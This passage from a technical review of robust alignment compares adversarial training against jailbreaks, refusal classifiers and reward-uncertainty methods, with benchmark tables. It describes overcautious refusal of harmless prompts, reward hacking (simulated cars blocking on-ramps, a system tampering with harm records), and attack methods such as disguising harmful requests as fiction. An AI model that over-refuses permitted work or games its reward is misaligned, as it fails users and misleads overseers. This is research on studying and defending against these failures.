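Later papers measured CAT's effects on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score fell from 75.4% to 67.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 63.0% to 60.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Hu and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU with their own version of CAT, but the share of XSTest's 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%.

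Exam questions like those in MMLU seldom reveal over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues also note that researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user, so a model that refuses most requests in conversation can still score well.

### Internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) is the usual reference for targeted LAT, which chooses perturbations that push the model towards a particular harmful answer and trains it to refuse anyway. Deeper layers are thought to represent meaning more abstractly, so one perturbation may represent many differently worded attacks.

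Latent adversarial training (LAT) can reduce capability considerably. Le and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score from 75.4% to 45.8%, although its MMLU score dropped by only 1.7 points. Llama 2, an older model, fell from 24.4% to 7.7% on GSM8K.

They propose an alternative that never shows the model a harmful request and instead applies the same kind of attack to 66 statements from personality questionnaires. For example, the model is trained to disagree with "I insult people" while the attack pushes it to agree. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.7 points. But on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, they report refusal rates of 97.3% for their method and 99.6% for LAT.

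These rates don't show how much over-refusal the training added, because the test's designers picked prompts that widely used models already refuse. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also measured the untrained model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused 53% of the prompts before this training, 66% after the personality method and 99% after LAT, increases of 13 and 46 percentage points. The increases in the earlier study could be quite different, since it used Llama models and a different mix of statements.

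The LAT model in the follow-up lost little on the capability benchmarks because the researchers stopped training when its scores began to fall. Those scores did not show that the model refused nearly everything on the harder test.

The follow-up used perturbations with a radius of 6 at the embeddings and at four layers inside the network. Attack success fell as the radius grew, but fell little further beyond a radius of 1. No one can say which sentences a radius of 6 covers, so a user can infer very little from it about what the model will withstand.

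### Prompts written by another model

A model can withstand strong attacks on its training prompts and still fail on a prompt that wasn't among them. Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model to write prompts that might lead to it. Most chatbots generate text from left to right, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can work backwards from an answer to a prompt.

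For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were training. They then attacked the embeddings of these prompts as in CAT, but set the radius to infinity and limited only the number of attack steps, which shows how little the radius means in this setting.

They prove that the quality of the generated prompts limits the protection:

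$$\big|\text{robust loss on real prompts}-\text{robust loss on generated prompts}\big|\;\le\;2M\tau$$

M is the largest possible loss, and τ is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same harmful answer. This distance is the most that the two distributions differ in the probability of any event. If τ is 0.1, the losses can still differ by a fifth of M. The result is about an average over prompts, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who looks for the rare prompt that works.

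On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded for 36% of harmful behaviours after DAT and 88% after CAT. Each model answered 46.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so DAT gave more protection without more over-refusal. Training on 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the strongest attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, with about the same over-refusal. The quality of the prompts mattered as much as their number. At equal over-refusal, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

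*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model that writes the attack prompts. This attacker rewrites harmful requests, and its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting past the defending model's refusals and one for preserving the request's original aim. Because the scores are multiplied rather than added, the attacker earns almost nothing by removing the harmful part of a request. The defending model, Llama-3.1-8B, then trains on the successful rewrites.

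The researchers tested CHASE against five kinds of attack it had not trained on. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content was, with 0 for a refusal. The mean score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, and two further rounds of training brought the reduction to 76%. Protection against translated requests got slightly worse on one of the two test sets.

The defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%, but it answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts on XSTest. On MT-Bench, where another model marks open-ended answers out of 10, the defender's score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the loss was in categories that require reasoning, so over-refusal was not the only problem.

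### Learning to stop halfway through an answer

Most of these methods train the model to begin with a refusal, so it may keep answering if an attacker gets it to start with a few helpful words. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) trains the model to change course after it has begun a harmful answer.

Their method, ASD, uses two copies of the same model. The student sees the attacked prompt and writes an answer. The teacher sees the original request, which it would normally refuse, and calculates which tokens it would choose at each point in the student's answer. Training brings the student's choices closer to the teacher's:

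$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the original request, x̃ is the attacked one, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer written so far. The loss used in training approximates this sum. If the expected sum over the rest of the answer is K, the student's chance of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2). For example, if K is 0.02 and the teacher refuses 90% of the time from that point, the student refuses at least 80% of the time. If the teacher seldom refuses from that point, the bound guarantees only a very low refusal rate for the student, or none at all.

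ASD's attacked prompts come from several search methods, so it returns to the first kind of uncertainty set. Each training round involves about 228,000 attack attempts, which takes a lot of computation. The table gives results from the same set of tests. An attack on a harmful behaviour counts as successful if any of the main methods works.

| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
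|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| with DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| with ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| with LAT | 96% | 61.9% | 52.8% |
| with DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| with ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

Both "untrained" models had ordinary safety training but no adversarial training. MMLU scores fall by at most 1.9 points, while the share of harmless prompts answered falls by 27 to 53 points. LAT on Llama is a particularly poor trade-off, because it adds a lot of over-refusal and still leaves nearly every behaviour open to at least one attack.

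ASD made Qwen safer than DAT did but also more prone to over-refusal. It made Llama much safer than DAT did without more over-refusal. The difference may come from the ordinary conversations that ASD uses to keep the model's normal behaviour stable. Half of the prompts in Llama's set were harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, while Qwen's set had none. ASD needs ordinary conversations in any case, since Llama answered 75.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts after one round of training with them and none after one round without them.

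### Which harmless requests the models refuse

XSTest divides its harmless prompts into ten types with 25 prompts each, so one prompt changes a type's refusal rate by 4 percentage points. The table shows the refusal rates for eight of the types. CHASE started from a different model, and the table does not include that model's rates.

| Type of harmless prompt | Untrained Qwen | Qwen with DAT | Qwen with ASD | Llama with CHASE |
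|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in games or stories | 12 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Private details of fictional characters | 72 | 88 | 84 | 84 |
| Figurative language | 4 | 28 | 64 | 76 |
| Violent verbs with harmless targets | 4 | 36 | 80 | 72 |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 8 | 20 | 68 | 56 |
| Historical events | 0 | 56 | 44 | 32 |
| Definitions | 0 | 76 | 92 | 24 |
| Public facts about public figures | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

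CHASE mostly refuses fiction and figurative language but answers most factual prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which the attacking model often disguised harmful requests as fiction. They consider some of this over-refusal acceptable because it blocks a very common kind of jailbreak. That may suit a customer service chatbot, but it would be a serious defect in a tool for novelists. The high refusal rate for prompts about fictional characters' private details is weaker evidence that adversarial training causes over-refusal, because Qwen already refuses 72% of those prompts without it.

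ASD refuses requests for definitions as often as requests about violence in games or stories, so the loss of helpfulness isn't always limited to fiction. Some of its refusals are only partial. For example, when asked how to end a Python process, the model calls the request inappropriate and then gives the right commands. XSTest still counts this as a refusal.

The training data can keep these losses small. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The 1,000 training examples contain flawed reasoning that corrects itself. In 800 of them, the reasoning drifts towards helping with a harmful request and then stops. In the other 200, it starts towards refusing a harmless request and then concludes that the request is fine.

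For two of the models, scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by at most two points. DeepSeek-R1-7B went from 92.8% to 93.4% on one mathematics test and from 51.3% to 49.3% on a harder one with only 30 problems. The share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded against it fell from 26% to 9%, while its over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 16.8% to 18.0%. Over-refusal in Qwen3-4B rose from 10.8% to 12.5%. Increasing the share of examples about needless caution lowered over-refusal but let more attacks succeed.

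AdvChain loses little performance partly because it offers weaker protection. It trains on a fixed set of examples, whereas CAT, DAT and ASD search for the worst input for the current model. Zhu and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss indirect refusals. Akhondzadeh and colleagues counted 170 refusals for Qwen with ASD, and 169 of them were indirect.

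### Why a comparison across models can hide the trade-off

A large audit suggests that over-refusal may be unrelated to safety. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, with 0.8% and 0.2%.

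This shows that a model can be better than another in both respects, but it doesn't show that a developer can make one model safer without making it refuse more. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in how cautious they are. Suppose there are two models, each available in a strict and a lenient version:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
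|---|---|---|
| Weak, strict | 30% | 20% |
| Weak, lenient | 20% | 30% |
| Strong, strict | 20% | 10% |
| Strong, lenient | 10% | 20% |

Across these four invented versions, the correlation is exactly zero because the differences in skill raise it as much as the differences in caution lower it. Yet making either model stricter still means refusing 10 points more harmless prompts to block 10 points more harmful ones.

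One unusual model, Airavata, also has a large effect on the audit's result. It refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Without it, the published rates for the other 20 models have a correlation of about −0.40. A trade-off would produce a negative correlation like this, but with so few models it could still be chance. Measurement error also pulls the correlation towards zero. The two language models that judged the answers gave closely matching refusal rates, with a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful compliance rates matched much less closely, with a correlation of 0.36.

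Experiments that change one model at a time are better evidence, and they show a trade-off. Hu and colleagues varied the weight on ordinary behaviour and the number of attack steps, and found that settings with less over-refusal were generally less robust. DAT achieved better combinations of robustness and low over-refusal than older methods but did not remove the trade-off.

Over-refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and test. Without adversarial training, Llama-3-8B failed to answer 34% of XSTest's harmless prompts in Hu and colleagues' paper and 20% in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' paper. In the audit, it refused 4.2%. All of the audit's XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450, so Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have divided by all 450 prompts, including the 200 harmful ones. Dividing by the 250 harmless prompts would give 7.6%, still far below the other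 two. The remaining differences probably come from how each team formatted the prompts and judged the answers.

### Separate safeguard classifiers

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add another model that blocks harmful exchanges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers learn from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and they check both the user's prompts and the chatbot's answers. Because the chatbot's parameters stay the same, it loses no capability on exchanges that the classifiers let through.

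On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. This added computation recurs in every conversation, unlike the extra computation of adversarial training.

The increase of 0.38 points can't be compared directly with the 53 points that ASD added for Qwen on XSTest, because XSTest consists entirely of prompts likely to trigger a mistaken refusal. If one real request in a hundred were like those prompts, and ASD added no other refusals, it would raise the overall refusal rate by about 0.5 points. To find out which approach refuses more harmless requests, researchers would have to test both on the same conversations and against the same attacks.

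*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system. The original used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A later version reads the whole exchange, so it can judge an answer in context. The newest version first runs a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. It then checks suspicious exchanges by combining the probe with a larger external classifier.

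Checking in two stages saves computation because most conversations are harmless. Suppose the larger classifier adds 24% to the computation for an exchange, the probe adds almost nothing, and the probe sends 5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The average increase is then about 1.2%. The paper reports that the newest version was the most robust and the most efficient of the four, with an acceptable refusal rate.

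It measures robustness mainly by the number of serious weaknesses that human testers found per thousand queries, which adjusts for different amounts of testing. The refusal rates come from each system's first week in use, so changes in what users asked may explain part of the difference. The robustness result is also based on testing, so it provides some assurance but doesn't prove that the system is robust.

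### What a certificate for text can prove

Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful answers would first require an exact definition of a harmful answer. A safety filter's decisions are easier to certify because the filter either flags a prompt or lets it through.

Erase-and-check gives a simple guarantee against added text. Suppose a filter checks the whole prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end, and blocks the prompt if it flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. A filter that flags the original will therefore block the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added.

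If the filter catches 92% of unaltered harmful requests, erase-and-check guarantees that it will catch at least 92% of them under this attack. Each prompt needs 21 checks instead of one, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, up to 21% of harmless prompts could be blocked, although the actual share would probably be lower because the versions checked are so similar.

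The computation needed grows quickly as the filter covers more attacks. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere, the filter has to check every version of the prompt with up to three tokens removed, which is 166,751 versions for a 100-token prompt. Randomized smoothing can avoid checking them all by sampling versions with randomly deleted or replaced words, but its certificate still covers only a limited number of changes.

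Neither method covers a translation or a complete rewrite, which can change every token. If a certificate for replaced words guarantees that the filter flags every prompt within one word of a harmful request, the filter must also flag the harmless question about the process, because it is one word away from the harmful question about the neighbour. Erase-and-check avoids this conflict by covering only added text, but added text can also change what a request means. Erase-and-check would block a harmless prompt that quotes a dangerous question and then asks why a chatbot should refuse it, if the quotation comes first and the text after it is short enough to be erased.

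## Worst-case guarantees when the reward itself is uncertain

Training a chatbot against hostile prompts assumes that the training objective is right, but the objective is usually an estimate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Strong optimisation finds the answers that the reward model overrates, because an answer can score highly through the reward model's error as well as through its own quality.

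*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates reward hacking with a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars earned reward for raising the average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the drivers behind them never got on.

A worst-case guarantee against reward hacking needs an uncertainty set of reward functions. The guarantee is certain to hold only if the true reward is in that set.

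### The KL penalty as a worst case

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big]$$

Here r(a) is the measured reward of answer a, π(a) is the probability that the chatbot gives that answer, and π₀(a) is the probability that the reference gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the chatbot more often gives answers that the reference rarely gives.

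The penalty looks like a rule of thumb, but it is exactly a worst-case guarantee. Let D(a) be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer a, so that the true reward is r(a) − D(a). Then

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\min_{D}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi}[r-D]\;:\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{D/\beta}\big]\le 1\Big\}$$

To see why, take any error D in the set. Then

$$0\;\ge\;\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{D/\beta}\big]\;\ge\;\log\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}\,e^{D/\beta}\Big]\;\ge\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi}[D]}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

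The last step holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So no error in the set can lower the expected reward by more than β times the divergence. The error D = β log(π/π₀) lowers it by exactly that much, and it is in the set because exp(D/β) = π/π₀, which averages to 1 under π₀.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version for any convex penalty. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary who is penalised for departing from the measured reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived the explicit set of rewards the adversary can choose from under the KL penalty. Their β is the inverse of the one used here.

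A larger β makes the set larger, which gives more protection and less reward. Suppose the reference model writes one kind of flawed answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model gives it 5 points too many. All other answers have a true and measured reward of 0. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the measured reward, and rescales. The flawed answers make up 1.5% of the chatbot's output with β = 1, and practically all of it with β = 0.1.

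The same penalty also limits real improvements. If 10% of the reference model's answers are truly 1 point better than the rest, training raises that share to 23% with β = 1 and to almost 100% with β = 0.1. The stronger penalty lowers the average true reward by about 0.77 points compared with the weaker one.

Strictly speaking, the error in the first example is outside the set for both values of β. It is only just outside with β = 1, where exp(D/β) averages about 1.015, but far outside with β = 0.1, where the average is enormous. The proof still gives a guarantee, though it is weaker by β times the logarithm of that average. The guarantee weakens by 0.015 points with β = 1 and by 4.1 points, most of the 5-point error, with β = 0.1.

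This guarantee limits how low the true reward can go, but it doesn't promise an improvement on the reference. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case reward is the same for every answer the best policy might give. If that were the true reward, training would have achieved nothing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the measured gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The worst error in the set can cancel the part that comes from KL(π‖π₀).

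### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different safeguard, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by their measured utility and picks at random from the top share q of a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%.

The uncertainty set contains every hidden cost c(a) that is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution π₀, so

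$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac kq$$

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. If one base action in 10,000 causes harm, a 0.01-quantilizer causes harm at most 100 times as often, or once in 100 actions. It reaches that limit only if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%.

No other strategy has a better trade-off for this set. As *When to use quantilization* explains, an adversary can put the whole hidden cost on the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest factor. To keep the guarantee, a strategy must not raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Within that limit, it gets the most measured utility by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full 1/q and dropping the rest.

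How much expected utility a quantilizer loses depends on how rare the best actions are. If utility is spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer averages 99.5. But if one action in a million solves the problem and all others are worthless, it finds the solution only once in 10,000 attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about a model that imitates good human actions, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

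A smaller q can also make the guarantee worse. Suppose that each harm costs 10,000 points, so the average hidden cost of a base action is 1 point. With utility spread evenly as above, the guaranteed total is

$$100\Big(1-\frac q2\Big)-\frac1q$$

This is 49 points for pure imitation (q = 1) and −0.5 for q = 0.01. It peaks at about 86 points when q is 0.14.

The weak point is the base distribution. The bound is a multiple of k, so using it requires knowing k, and the records may contain no examples of rare disasters from which to estimate it. A base distribution that covers every action the system could physically take may make harmful actions so common that the bound is useless, while with one that covers only familiar actions, the system can't find a new solution.

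The assumption about hidden costs can also fail. *When to use quantilization* points out that if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as costs, the two may cancel out in the base distribution, while the quantilizer mostly picks actions with hidden costs. In that case, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Repetition also weakens the bound. A system that quantilizes three successive steps with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes a form of independence between the costs.

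Developers already use a similar method, best-of-n sampling, with language models. The model writes n answers and returns the one that the reward model rates highest. The hidden harm from the chosen answer can't exceed the total from all n answers, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, the bound on the chance of returning a harmful one is 1% for 100 samples and gives no guarantee for 10,000 or more.

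### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble represents the uncertainty set with a small number of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores. The lowest score is too high only if all five models overrate the answer. They also tried using the average score minus a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

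The experiments used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, as a substitute for human judgement. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles scored about 30% higher on this measure than single models. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people, the advantage grew to about 75%. Both cautious methods also kept improving as the number of samples grew, whereas the plain average eventually got worse with the noisy labels.

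In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough to stop the decline in true reward, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Taking the worst case over five models therefore allowed a much smaller KL set, and using both lowered performance less than the large KL set alone.

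These results depend on the models making different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each task by fine-tuning each of five pre-trained models five times. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but gave different scores to the answers that optimisation produced. When two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks tested. Ensembles drawn from different pre-training runs worked better than those that shared one, but they require several expensive pre-training runs.

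Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models' errors were correlated. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. When every reward model overrates the same answers, the lowest score is also too high, so using it offers no protection. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score worked less well than using the average, the median or the average minus a standard deviation.

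Later work mostly reduced the computation and memory that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several small output layers to one shared network and reports that this matches the performance of a full ensemble with less time and memory. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Sharing more of the network saves computation but may make an ensemble's members more likely to err in the same way.

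Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does for best-of-n sampling. If u(a) measures the uncertainty about answer a, subtracting λu(a) from the answer's score gives the lowest reward it could have if the score is off by at most λu(a). The true reward is within λu(a) of the score for every answer only if u(a) is large wherever the reward model is badly wrong, including where it is confidently wrong.

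### Rewards that correlate with the truth

Laidlaw and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between the proxy reward and the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Developers choose proxies because of such correlations. Average speed, for example, looks like a good measure of traffic because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the reference policy.

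Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all rewards with a given correlation. If the new policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations, the worst-case change in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is

$$\rho g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

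The first term is the part of the gain that the correlation supports, and the second is the most that the unrelated part of the true reward can subtract from it. With ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2 when χ² is 2, but when χ² is 5, the policy might do 0.4 worse than the reference. Unlike the KL guarantee, this one applies to the improvement over the reference.

The chi-squared divergence χ² increases much more than KL when rare behaviour becomes common. In the earlier example with β = 1, flawed answers rose from 0.01% to 1.5% of the output. The KL divergence for that change is 0.06, but χ² is 2.1.

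Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a slightly looser bound and used it to justify a χ² penalty, which they tested in five environments. They measured divergence both in the actions the policies choose in each situation and in occupancy, which is how often the policies end up in each situation and take each action there. The choice of measure matters because small changes in behaviour can add up. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but left simulated patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

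The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
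| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the reference everywhere. The χ² penalty on occupancy prevented this and kept 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic policy. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of decisions, and the best policy was probably too different from the reference to be reached under the penalty. For the chatbot, which gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring divergence are the same, and the advantage of χ² over KL is within the variation between runs.

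These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weight of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which nobody can do in a real application. Liu and colleagues instead chose the ρ that gave the best worst-case return, with values ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they acknowledge that no principled method exists. A developer could estimate the correlation by having people carefully score a sample of the reference's behaviour, if people can judge it.

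Even a correct ρ does not limit how bad the true reward could be for behaviour that the reference never shows, so both bounds apply only to policies that avoid such behaviour altogether. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method still showed such behaviour, partly because the network that estimates the divergence had received too little training. Their worst-case returns leave out the runs that contained it, and they report its share separately, so the returns alone make those policies look safer than they are.

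The new method's policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's, and competitive true rewards. In the chatbot task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case return than the new method.

The set of all correlated rewards includes many implausible ones, which makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a smaller set, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features such as speed and the distance between cars. The policy trained on this set had the best worst-case performance over rewards of that form. But the gain came from excluding rewards that depend on other features. When the evaluation used features that were missing from training, this policy's performance declined, while the policy trained on the full set lost very little.

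### Uncertain preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the recorded comparisons. For each pair, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\Big]\Big)$$

where y⁺ is the answer that people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ turns the bracket into a probability between 0 and 1. The chatbot thus has an implied probability that people prefer y⁺. Robust versions guard against every distribution of comparisons close to the recorded one. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys some that use Wasserstein balls, which also cover comparisons similar to the recorded ones.

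Researchers disagree about which parts of the data to treat as uncertain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only people's choices as uncertain. The developer controls the prompts and the answers, so collecting more data reduces the uncertainty about them, but it is unlikely to settle what people prefer. *TPO* (2026) allows for uncertainty at three levels: the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group and the preferences for each prompt.

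For a single pair of answers, uncertainty about preferences is a range of probabilities. If 70% of people preferred the first answer and the uncertainty set allows an error of 10 percentage points, the robust solution is to train as if the share were 60%. If the recorded share is 55%, the range includes an even split, and the robust solution is to learn nothing from the pair. Protection therefore reduces performance most on questions where opinion is divided, and the chatbot stays closer to the reference model on them.

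A range like this covers random disagreement but not a shared bias. If 70% of raters prefer a longer answer that only 30% would choose after checking the facts, the true share is far outside a 10-point range. A range wide enough to include 30% would also include an even split, so the chatbot would learn nothing from any pair with 70% agreement. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limits of robust DPO and warns that conservatism can reduce average utility.

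### The most cautious plausible theory

An AI system can also use a worst case to decide whether a single action is safe enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works and what counts as harm. It blocks an action if any theory that is plausible enough given the data assigns too high a probability to harm.

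To choose the set, they rank the theories by their posterior probability, which combines initial plausibility with fit to the data. A theory is in the set if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Consider four invented theories about one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
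| C | 8% | 60% |
| D | 2% | 0% |

The average probability of harm is 8.4%. With α = 0.1, the set contains A and B, so the worst case is 10%. With α = 0.05, the set also contains C, and the worst case rises to 60%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 20% would therefore allow the action at α = 0.1 and block it at α = 0.05.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, the set contains that theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the worst case over the set is at least the true probability of harm. The guarantee doesn't require independent data, but the true theory must be among those considered and start with a nonzero probability.

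The guardrail was tested on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. The options' average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent can make up to 25 choices, so even a 10% risk of explosion per choice would mean a 93% chance of an explosion by the 25th choice.

Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little, so explosions were frequent, and the agent earned more reward until the explosions began to cut games short. Values in between performed much like a guardrail that uses the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the average also prevented all explosions when its limit was strict enough,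 so the experiment doesn't show a clear advantage for using the worst case.

The proof requires an α far too small for the guardrail to be useful. The game has 1,024 equally likely combinations of hidden values, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. With large values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the proof guarantees, but mainly for the safer options. It usually underestimated the risk of options with a 50% chance of an explosion, where a mistake matters most.

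A small α does help when more data can't separate two theories. For example, "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" predict the same observations as long as the records are accurate. An average of the theories may give most of the weight to the wrong one, but a small enough α probably keeps both in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

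## Whether alignment requires a worst-case guarantee

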